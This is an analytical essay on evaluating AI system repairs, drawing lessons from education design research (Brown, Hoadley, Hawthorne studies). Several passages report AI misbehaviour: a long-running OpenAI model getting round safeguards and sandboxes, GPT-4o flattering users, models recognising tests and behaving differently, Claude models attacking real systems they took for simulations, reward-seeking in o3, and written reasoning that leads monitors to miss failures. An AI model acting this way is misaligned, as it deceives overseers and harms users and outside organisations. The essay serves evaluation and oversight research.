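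The answer would bear on Zvi Mowshowitz's objection, made on thezvi, that the safeguards worked mostly by catching the model's attempts and helping it retain its instructions, and left its motivation to break the rules in place. Results like the invented ones would largely support him. They would also matter to OpenAI, which kept adjusting the monitor after restoring access so that people would be interrupted less often. Loosening the monitor is risky if it prevents most of the failures, but the company has much more room to do so if the retraining prevents them.

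Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI reported that it had not observed "any serious circumvention of safeguards". How much this shows depends partly on the number of sessions, which the company did not give. If the original model broke through in one session in a hundred, a model with no improvement would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 sessions without doing so. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 sessions to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The model would have run far fewer sessions in a month than a chatbot does, because it works on one task for days and only a limited group of staff had access to it.

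The word "serious" narrows the claim further. Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI had probably seen circumventions it considered less serious. In the replay, only a timeout had stopped a command to kill every process within reach, and OpenAI had rated the command as minor. If OpenAI judges severity by what happened rather than by what the model tried to do, it will not count near misses.

"Observed" is also a qualification, because the monitor was both one of the repairs and a main way of measuring whether they had worked. A better monitor should normally record more failures, so a fall in recorded failures after its introduction would be fairly convincing evidence of improvement. But if the model found a route that the monitor could not detect, no failures would be recorded in those weeks anyway. By October, OpenAI was testing its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and auditing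 current internal traffic, which is a way to look for what the monitor misses.

The conditions of use may also have changed, since staff who knew about the incidents may have given the model tighter instructions or safer tasks. The statement also covers only the staff's use of one model. It leaves out misalignment during training and evaluation, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses as part of its subject.

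Those several weeks are reasonable evidence that the repaired system did not fail constantly, but weak evidence that serious failures had become rarer, and almost no evidence about which repair had helped.

### Running both versions at once

The most direct remedy is a randomised A/B test that runs both versions over the same period. News events, holidays and a change of grader then affect both groups alike. Users don't choose their version, and the mix of tasks starts out the same in both groups. People may still abandon one version faster than the other, so the company has to keep counting how many leave each one.

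OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses such tests. After its safety checks, it gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their usage patterns. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the outcomes the company measures. Tests like these favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew for flattering people, because they did not measure flattery in enough detail.

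The same update showed the limits of testing changes one at a time. OpenAI often tests many small training adjustments independently and then combines them in one model. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have encouraged flattery when combined. Campbell and Stanley made a similar criticism of 1920s education research, which varied one thing at a time and so could not detect effects that depended on two things together. To detect every such effect, a company would need to test every combination of changes, which means eight versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten. In practice, the company can test the finished package against the old version, which shows whether the package is better but not which changes helped.

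Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes a very large number of conversations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 failures per 100,000 conversations to 5, a company needs about 470,000 conversations with each version. If the rate starts at one in ten million and falls by half, the company needs about 470 million with each. A test on a small number of users produces far fewer conversations than that, and it may also be too short to detect harms that develop over months.

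*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post written after the GPT-4o episode, raises a different objection, that companies use A/B tests to decide which updates to release and so implicitly optimise their models for keeping users. If the version people return to most often keeps winning, a company could unintentionally end up with a model that encourages dependence. This is a reason to count harms as well as popularity when choosing the winner, though it does not invalidate the comparisons.

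An A/B test usually ends when the company picks a version. To study slower effects, the company can keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for several months. Both groups then experience the same events, and their users have the same time to gain skill. This is hard to justify ethically when the old version has a dangerous fault. OpenAI could not responsibly have left half its staff with an unmonitored model that broke out of sandboxes, so replays in sealed copies were a better choice. For a less urgent repair, a company can give everyone the new version in random order. This allows a fair comparison during the rollout, which may last only a few days.

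### Recording what changed and what should follow

When a company cannot randomise, it can at least keep the phase-by-phase record that Collins and colleagues ask for, so that others can see which changes coincided. Their example is Diana Joseph's video-making club. In 1996 Joseph began with a whole class of 33 pupils, whose interest in video varied widely. For the next phase she introduced certificates for skills such as camera work, moved the club to after school and reduced it to ten pupils chosen for their interest in video. If the pupils then worked harder, the certificates may have helped, but so may the smaller group or the selection of keener children. A reader can identify these possible explanations from the record, but cannot tell how much each contributed.

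OpenAI's July report gives reasons for its repairs, as Collins and colleagues would want, but not the date of each change or the number of sessions before and after it. Under Collins and colleagues' rule, every update to ChatGPT's system prompt would start a new phase. With the dates and session counts for each phase, Williams and colleagues could have begun to separate the effects of OpenAI's changes from the effects of shifts in what users requested.

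During a trial, design researchers may have to change a lesson quickly and on intuition, as a company does in an emergency. After the trial, they also do a retrospective analysis, in which they work through all the data and state what evidence each kind of conclusion requires. They sometimes ask team members to argue for different interpretations. In the July case, one analyst could argue that the monitor had made the difference, another that the retraining had, and a third that staff had simply set easier tasks. If the tasks turned out to be just as hard as before, that would rule out the third explanation, but retrospective analysis cannot supply a comparison that nobody made.

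The later analysis is more useful if the team has committed itself beforehand to what each change should do, as Sandoval recommends with his conjecture maps. OpenAI's repairs could have had a map like this:

| Repair | What it should do during a task | What the logs should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Training to remember instructions | The model still follows its restrictions after many hours | Fewer attempts to get round them |
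| Monitor | The session pauses when the model tries | As many attempts, but fewer that succeed |
| Better view and more control for users | Users notice trouble early and step in | More sessions that users stop themselves |

The new evaluations have no row because they do nothing during a task and can affect the model's behaviour only through what OpenAI does with the results. The other repairs should show up differently in ordinary logs, so the company could learn something about their separate effects. If attempts were made as often as before and only a smaller share succeeded, the retraining would explain little of the improvement.

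Sandoval argues that the parts of a design work through one another, and that researchers should not read a map as a list of factors with separate effects. OpenAI's monitor, for example, pauses the session and alerts the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. To decide well, the user needs a clear view of what the model was doing, but that view does little good if nobody is looking. The monitor and the improved view may therefore have had a joint effect that cannot be credited to either alone.

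A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Fewer attempts to get out could mean that the retraining had worked, but could equally mean that staff had become more careful about what they asked for. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to give the new tasks to the original model in a sealed environment and see whether it still tried to get out.

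## When the people studying the system also built it

OpenAI built the long-running model, designed its repairs, chose the tasks for the replay, judged which of the remaining failures were minor and wrote the report. Ann Brown was in much the same position when she studied classrooms that she was also redesigning.

People who study their own work can distort the findings without being dishonest. They can change what happens, as when a researcher helps a struggling group of pupils and later records that the group did well. They can choose measurements that miss their design's worst effects. They can also report only the results they find most telling. Each problem needs its own remedy, because an independent examiner who marks the pupils' work will not discover that somebody helped them, and a company that publishes all its results will not reveal a harm it never measured.

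### The Hawthorne effect

Brown had helped to develop "reciprocal teaching", in which pupils take turns leading a small group through a text by asking questions about it, summarising it, clearing up difficulties and predicting what comes next. Her critics suggested that the pupils' reading improved only because researchers were taking an interest in them. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory where researchers studied working conditions in the 1920s and 1930s.

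Nakahara, then an education researcher at Osaka University, sets out Brown's reply in a detailed summary of her 1992 paper. To rule out a Hawthorne effect, Brown would have had to vary one factor at a time, which she could not do because she had redesigned the whole classroom at once. But she also said that she hoped for a Hawthorne effect. She would be satisfied if pupils came to think better at very little cost and a theory could explain why.

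Her answer makes sense for someone who wants to improve a particular classroom. According to a textbook chapter, *Improvement due to nonspecific effects of intervention*, most therapists would similarly count a client's growing confidence as a real benefit even if it came from the attention and not the technique. But the chapter adds that it is still important to know whether the technique has an effect of its own. A school that adopts reciprocal teaching gets the procedure without Brown's team, so its head teacher needs to know how much the team contributed.

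The factory studies provide little evidence of the effect. In *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, Jones (1992) reanalysed data from a test room where five women assembled electrical relays from April 1927 to June 1932, while researchers repeatedly changed their rest breaks, hours and other conditions. He found that in weeks with a major change, all five main workers produced slightly less per hour than in the week before, although several textbooks claim that output rose whatever the researchers did. One worker, for example, went from 70.3 relays an hour to 69.6. After allowing for the direct effects of rest, working days, illness, weather and poor raw materials, Jones still found no consistent gain from the changes themselves. He could not rule out that the move to the test room had raised output for the whole five years, because the researchers had no control group.

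There were also more ordinary reasons for output to rise. Early on, the company began paying the women according to their own small group's output instead of the whole plant's. In January 1928 it replaced two of them, apparently largely because they had been holding back their work. Those two had averaged about 52 relays an hour, and their replacements went on to average 69.5 and 73. Other changes over the years may account for some of that gap, but replacing slower workers with faster ones would raise output even without a psychological effect.

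Researchers can test for the Hawthorne effect directly with two control groups, as a World Bank blog post explains. One group goes through all the tests and observations but doesn't receive the new programme, while the other doesn't know about the study. Any difference between them comes from being studied. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) found 86 education studies with a control group meant to deal with the effect. Researchers had given these groups extra attention, told them they were in an experiment or kept them busy with another activity. In 38 of the studies, Adair and his colleagues could compare such a group with an untreated one.

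On average, giving more weight to the more precise studies, the tested programmes raised results by 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The special control groups gained 0.01 standard deviations, which would barely move the same pupil. Their true gain could plausibly be as high as 0.08, enough to reach about the 53rd percentile. Adair and colleagues also found that researchers meant different things by the Hawthorne effect and rarely justified how they controlled for it, so some version of it may matter in some settings. Still, there is little reason to dismiss a classroom result just because the pupils knew they were being watched.

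Most people who use a chatbot probably never think of themselves as subjects in a study either, though models that react to being tested are a separate problem. The more serious risk is that the researchers make a specific change that alters the result, such as replacing two workers, and then forget to count it as part of the experiment.

Brown warned that researchers may pick out favourable episodes to report. She called this the "Bartlett effect" and thought it especially strong when they edit interviews and transcripts. Her remedy was to ask everyone involved, including ethnographers, teachers and children, to write a note whenever something interesting happened. This gave other people a say in what went into the record, and a child might notice something that a psychologist did not want to see. But interesting moments are still not a fair sample, so researchers would also need to report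 some lessons chosen at random. AI companies have the same problem when they illustrate a report with a few striking conversations.

### Who wrote the anonymous comments

Christopher Hoadley's work on anonymous comments shows in detail how designers can produce the behaviour they are studying. He and a colleague, Sherry Hsi, brought their discussion software into a science class of 12- and 13-year-olds. Pupils could post under their own names with a picture of their face, or under a false identity such as Minnie Mouse. The researchers believed that a discussion teaches well only if everybody can join in, and they knew that girls are often at a disadvantage in spoken class discussions.

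Girls posted significantly more of the anonymous comments than boys did. In interviews, girls said the main advantage of online discussion was that it saved them from embarrassment. The obvious reading was that girls needed anonymity to feel safe enough to contribute.

The researchers then ran a study they expected to be a replication, making some pupils use their real names and others post anonymously. If girls needed anonymity, they should have contributed less under their own names. The researchers found no significant difference in participation between the groups, and no sign that girls and boys reacted differently.

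Later interviews made this more puzzling. Many girls who said they valued the option of anonymity had never used it. About half the pupils chose which comments to read partly by who had written them, and many said they avoided anonymous ones. A girl who hid her name to be heard was therefore likely to lose some readers. The team had been counting the comments pupils posted, but inclusion also depended on whether anyone read them.

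Hoadley and his colleagues reexamined their existing data and noticed that some discussions were full of anonymous comments while others had few. By watching pupils and chatting with them in class, they found that many skimmed the existing comments before posting, and posted anonymously if most of those were anonymous. The researchers had written the earliest comments themselves. They had learned that an empty discussion intimidated pupils, so they started each one with a few opinions, and they left their names off so that nobody would take these as the official answer. Anonymous posting had not spread in discussions where pupils posted before reading anything.

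The designers had influenced how pupils behaved, and then treated that behaviour as evidence of what pupils wanted. In response, they made pupils give an opinion before seeing anyone else's, and told them to revise it whenever they changed their minds. Anonymous posting fell significantly, while pupils took part as much as before and girls still contributed at least their share. Hoadley concluded that heavy use of anonymity had been a sign of failure.

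Hoadley's copying explanation accounts for why anonymity clustered in certain discussions but not why girls chose it more often, since boys and girls saw the same opening comments. Perhaps girls were more likely to read before they posted, or perhaps the original explanation was partly right. Hoadley's article doesn't give figures that would show how much of the anonymity came from copying. The remedy also combined new software with new instructions, so their effects can't be separated. The researchers could have settled more of this with an experiment that opened half the discussions with signed comments and half with anonymous ones, then compared what girls and boys did in each.

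Hoadley recommends experiments when researchers suspect that a result is a by-product of their own involvement. He also thinks they have a duty to record their own actions during a study, just as they record those of teachers and pupils. In his own project, the teacher began introducing the software as something special and experimental when pupils were becoming used to chat rooms elsewhere. A researcher comparing classes from different years would need to know about that change.

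### The flattering update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went wrong in a similar way, but with ChatGPT's users in place of a single class. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, which gives a model's answers scores, called rewards, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later concluded that the changes in the update had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

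Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister and asks who was right. One answer explains how each of them might have seen it, and another tells him that he was right. If he gives the second answer a thumbs-up, training makes answers like it more common. By adding a reward for thumbs-ups, OpenAI encouraged flattery, though it did not want flattery any more than Hoadley wanted anonymous comments.

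OpenAI then tested the update. The results looked good both on prepared test questions and in A/B tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery. The company's own choices had shaped what it measured, which made the A/B results much less reassuring than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and was now checking whether users approved. The man who had quarrelled with his sister would have voted for the new version again. Although the ratings and the A/B tests looked like separate evidence, both could favor a model that flattered users.

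But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to a new model at length before its launch, thought this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's managers weighed a few people's vague unease against favourable numbers from several sources, and trusted the numbers. This went wrong without anyone needing to hide anything. The managers selected the evidence inside the company, before any outsider saw the model, and set aside the only evidence that came from people reading whole conversations in which flattery could appear.

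OpenAI rolled out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. He pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, had "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy but had not turned it into a test that updates had to pass.

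OpenAI first published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it would revise its use of feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it published the longer account that describes the new reward, the missing test and the testers' unease. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, found the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good "outage postmortem", a report in which engineers explain what broke and why after a service fails.

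The longer account is good evidence about how OpenAI made its decision, partly because it shows the company ignoring a warning. It is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery, because OpenAI suspected that the new reward had combined with other changes to produce it. The company could measure the reward's effect by training one version with it and one without, then comparing how often each told users what they wanted to hear. The account includes no such comparison.

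### What insiders can see

Hoadley makes the strongest case for letting designers study their own work. He argues that if his team had run only laboratory experiments, it would very likely have misunderstood the role of gender and anonymity. They found the answer because they knew who had written the opening comments and were in the room when pupils read them. An outside evaluator with the same data might have noticed that the use of anonymity clustered, but would have had no reason to suspect that the earlier researchers had influenced it.

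This is partly true, but the follow-up experiment deserves some of the credit. The researchers had a plausible theory, supported by interviews, and little reason to doubt it until the experiment produced a result they didn't expect. Their closeness to the class then helped them explain that result.

The GPT-4o episode also supports Hoadley up to a point. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt. According to Fortune, he compared it with the prompt used after the withdrawal, looking for changes that might have caused the flattery. This was a sensible approach for an outsider, but he could reach only the prompt and had no way to discover that OpenAI had added a reward during training. Without the company's own account, outsiders might still be blaming the system prompt.

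But being close to the system was not enough for OpenAI to make the right decision. Its testers were close enough to sense that something was wrong, but the people who approved the launch relied on summaries. Users recognised the problem within days, without knowing anything about rewards. Insiders are better placed to explain a failure because they know what they changed, but they have much less of an advantage in recognising one. They also have a stake in the answer when they judge whether their own repair has worked.

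### Separating the roles

One safeguard is to have someone other than the designers evaluate a system. A chapter by Susan McKenney and two of the editors of a 2006 book, edited by van den Akker and colleagues, discusses the conflict that arises when design researchers also implement and evaluate their own designs. Collins and colleagues illustrate design research with a study of Diana Joseph's video-making club. Joseph at first combined several roles, then divided them up in the club's third phase. Researchers on a small project may have to wait until a later phase to do this, because at the start nobody else understands the design well enough to run or judge it.

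A large AI company can separate the roles from the beginning, and OpenAI does to some extent, since it employs testers as well as people who train models. But the testers also need some power over the result. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers could express unease without stopping the launch. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for flattery to its launch process, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the numbers looked good. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the concerns that researchers reportedly raised in testing prevailed. This is what we would expect if the new rule was working, though a more alarming fault or a more nervous company could have led to the same decision.

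Separating the people who test a system from the people who train it has limits when both work for the same company. Both often own shares in the company, and both want the launch to go well. The separation also doesn't help with measurements that nobody in the company has thought of.

### Predictions and outside access

Predictions made in advance, such as those in Sandoval's conjecture maps, also protect researchers from their own hindsight, especially if the researchers can't change the record later. Hoadley's follow-up shows why this is useful even without a formal register. The team expected a replication, so it could not easily pretend afterwards that it had predicted finding no difference. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have stated before the A/B test how often the new model might agree with users who were plainly wrong, and at what rate it would stop the launch. Doing so would have forced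 somebody to notice that the company wasn't measuring this rate.

OpenAI's researchers have made at least one serious attempt to record forecasts before seeing how a model behaved in use. They did so for GPT-5.4, but the practice is far from routine. The company's reports on GPT-3 and on the long-running model describe what staff had expected only in retrospect, with no dated prediction that a reader could check. A company that wanted to keep its plans from competitors could still give a sealed forecast to an outside body and publish it after the release.

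Predictions do not help if the people who built the system also decide what to predict. Outside assessors can ask questions the developer would not have thought of or would rather not ask. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used for its own AI agents. The following month, OpenAI announced a pilot with embedded assessors, which extends this kind of access.

The value of such access depends on its terms. Assessors can check for selective reporting if they choose which conversations to sample, but if the company chooses, they can check only whether it described its examples correctly. Assessors who arrive after a launch can examine the tests but can't observe how managers weighed them. If the company can veto publication, readers won't know whether silence means the assessors found nothing. For the reasons Hoadley gives, outsiders also depend on the developer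 for explanations, so they work best alongside insiders who are free to tell them what changed.

### Publishing failures

A developer can also publish its mistakes. OpenAI has done this more than once, and other companies can use its accounts to check whether their own launch tests have the same gaps. Anyone who trains a model on users' ratings now has a good reason to measure flattery separately.

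The GPT-4o account, however, is weak evidence of the company's candour, because users had already noticed the flattery and were complaining about it. OpenAI's reports of calculator hacking and of the disguised login credential are stronger evidence, because outsiders were unlikely to notice either and the company could probably have kept both secret.

Readers see only the failures that OpenAI chose to describe, and cannot tell whether these are nearly all the failures it found or only the most interesting tenth. To settle that, a company would have to decide before a deployment which kinds of failure it will report, count every such failure, and let an outside assessor compare the published list with its internal records.

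## Failures that stay hidden from the developer

A developer can repair or publish only the failures it has noticed. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) uses this point to argue against relying on trial and error to make AI safe. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that engineers in most fields improve a design by testing it and fixing what goes wrong. If that also works for AI, he expects humanity to survive, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on how it might fail. AI might become powerful so suddenly that nobody gets a second try, or a model might behave well in order to deceive its developers. But he puts more weight on a more ordinary possibility, that developers simply don't notice a problem, which can happen without a sudden jump in power or any deception.

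### The manager's dashboard

Wentworth imagines an executive who worries about errors in the company's software, so he pays programmers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also find that they can earn the bonus by stopping the software from reporting errors it detects. The dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have the same trouble as before, and the service probably gets worse over time because more problems go undetected.

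Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings of its answers is "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. Suppose the model summarises long contracts and the raters skim. They mark down a garbled summary, but not a fluent one that omits a penalty clause on page 31. Training will then remove the garbled summaries and leave the omissions. This can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone, so even weak models can have the problem.

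His argument covers two effects with very different consequences. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 summaries contain a serious mistake, and raters notice 80 of them.

| | Mistakes raters notice | Mistakes raters miss | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After training that repairs | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| After training that hides | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The raters see an 87.5 per cent improvement in both cases. If training repairs the mistakes they notice, the model actually improves by 70 per cent. If training only hides those mistakes, the model is no better than before. Wentworth's objection has some force even when training repairs mistakes, because the developer doesn't hear about two-thirds of those that remain. But his harsh verdict on approval training depends on hiding being common, and real training probably repairs some mistakes and hides others.

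To find out how much, the developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training. It could pay lawyers to read a random sample of the summaries in full. If the mistakes that raters miss become rarer along with the ones they notice, the training is doing more than hiding faults, which would be evidence against Wentworth's view.

Studies of real conversations support his point that ordinary feedback misses a lot. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 78 per cent of the failures it identified, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, so a developer that relied on complaints would miss them. The researchers still found these failures in the transcripts, which suggests that a developer could find them by looking there too. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan,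 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search conversations for unknown kinds of misbehaviour, with users' responses as the clue. This should work best on failures that annoy or puzzle somebody. It would probably have done little to expose calculator hacking, since the users got correct answers.

Wentworth anticipates the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and the world survives. He replies that twentieth-century technology limited the damage organisations could do, and that hidden problems often come out only after a disaster. The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because companies that hide their faults tend to lose customers to those that don't, and courts and regulators can intervene. But those corrections depend on someone tracing the harm to its source while there is still time to fix it.

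Leaded petrol is an example of how long a harm can stay hidden. It made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory trial would have revealed what it did to people, because the damage appeared only after decades of widespread use. Public use was in effect the test, and it revealed the harm only after a great many people had breathed the lead.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the software in Wentworth's example, a language model can often tell who is looking at it, and it may behave differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They gave complete transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also used automated monitors to search the reasoning the model writes before it answers. One monitor looked for explicit statements that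 the model was undergoing an alignment test, and another for any reasoning about oversight, such as how somebody would grade the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Detector called it a test | Model wrote that it was in an alignment test | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
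| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Coding tests (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| OpenAI's internal coding tests | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The detector's near-perfect scores are less remarkable than they look because it relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It was also answering a direct question, so its success does not show that the model noticed the same cues while working. Some of the real conversations the detector labelled as tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

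A model that recognises a test for scheming can work out what behaviour the testers hope to see and produce it. Recognising a test matters much less in mathematics, because a model cannot solve a problem merely by knowing that it comes from an exam. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in more than three-fifths of the scheming tests, but in only about one in 830 samples of real traffic. Automated graders also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed traffic.

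These results are a good reason to study real use, because a model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. They are not a reason to release an untested model, since the replayed conversations looked almost as natural as the real ones and can be run without a release. The results also do not show how much GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour when it recognised a test. To measure that, researchers would have to give it the same tasks with and without the cues that reveal a test.

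### What the model does not write down

The two right-hand columns reflect only what GPT-5.2 wrote. If a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it, the monitors will classify the model as unaware.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude into words. One model describes the activity, and another reconstructs it from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activity. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed signs that Claude was aware of being tested in cases where it did not say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog article about the method, reports signs of this awareness on 26 per cent of the problems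 in a coding test and in less than 1 per cent of real traffic. Claude's internal activity therefore differed sharply between tests and real use.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who sees written references to oversight halve between two models might conclude that the new model cares less about being watched, when it is only writing down less of its reasoning.

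The same difficulty arises when developers observe real use. OpenAI's graders also read the model's reasoning when they look for misalignment in production traffic, and they often need it to detect deception. If a model stops writing down its intentions, the measured rate of deception may fall in both the tests and production traffic.

### Taking real systems for a simulation

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models did serious harm by gaining unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Developers usually worry about a different problem, that a model will behave too well when it thinks it is in a test.

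In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that conflicted with finishing the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

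Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests the task influenced how the model interpreted its surroundings. In later questioning, the model was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

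Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic found no single cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would make test results hard to interpret, because a model might act more cautiously if it suspects someone is grading it, or more destructively if it thinks nothing it touches is real. Its behaviour in real use then depends partly on whether it can tell real use from a simulation, which these models could not do reliably.

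None of the models tried to conceal what it had done, but Anthropic didn't identify one incident from January 2026 until August, even though the evidence was in its own records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained the incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

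One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident even with access to the transcript. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions, which shows that written reasoning can cause a monitor to miss failures.

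The investigation also produced some evidence against the view that training only hides faults rather than fixing them. Anthropic built a new test of biased reasoning from 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 for the best behaviour to 10 for the worst. Most of its older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely or measuring it across training runs, so training models to look good on that measure is unlikely to explain the improvement. Like the lawyers reading contract summaries, the new test came from outside the training. But newer models may just be better at recognising what a simulated scenario is testing.

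### Learning what the grader wants

The grader that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning may be a person, another model or a simple program. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what users want, but the model might instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised an experiment to test which of the two a model has learned.

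Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing a list in code, while users prefer an ordinary loop. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies to write code. If the first copy uses the compact style 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if the model follows neither graders nor users, and negative if it follows users.

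Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

The researchers found a similar pattern in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's.

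The researchers tested the method on a model that others had trained to reward-hack. Its gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The finding about o3 is narrower because it comes from one training run and is not direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also limits the finding to some coding and alignment tasks.

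If a developer finds that its model breaks promises and penalises this in training, the failure may seem to disappear. The model may have learned to keep promises, or it may have learned only that graders now punish broken ones. In either case, it would behave the same way wherever it expected a grader to check. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns a reward. Over many such corrections, the model might develop better habits, or it might learn in detail what its developer can detect.

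Real use could expose the difference if the model does not expect to be graded there. That advantage may not last, since the researchers count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, and a developer that trains on every failure its monitor catches gives the model a reason to treat it as one. The developer could avoid this by keeping some of its checks out of training, but it would then have to fix the faults they reveal another way.

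### Several independent checks

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that early work on aligning powerful AI will depend on trial and error. It proposes that developers build about half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, which it compares to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. These include attempts to provoke bad behaviour, inspection of the model's internal activity, and monitoring after release. If one gives a warning, the essay recommends that the developer look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again, rather than merely mask the first symptom.

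The benefit of using several checks depends on how independent they are. If each of six checks misses 30 per cent of misaligned models, and the misses are unrelated, about seven misaligned models in 10,000 will pass all six. But if one in ten can fool every check for the same reason, at least 1,000 in 10,000 will pass. Several monitors would be little better than one if a model's claim to be in a simulation misled them all. Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5 suggests that monitors can be made to differ by showing one the model's reasoning and another only its actions.

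The essay also describes a way the method can fail: with enough attempts, a misaligned model may pass the checks by chance. Suppose every attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and the checks together miss one such model in a hundred. The chance that at least one has passed is 18 per cent after 20 attempts and about even after 70. The developer stops when a model passes, even though that model is misaligned. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three checks might fail after a handful of rounds. It also expects the approach to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

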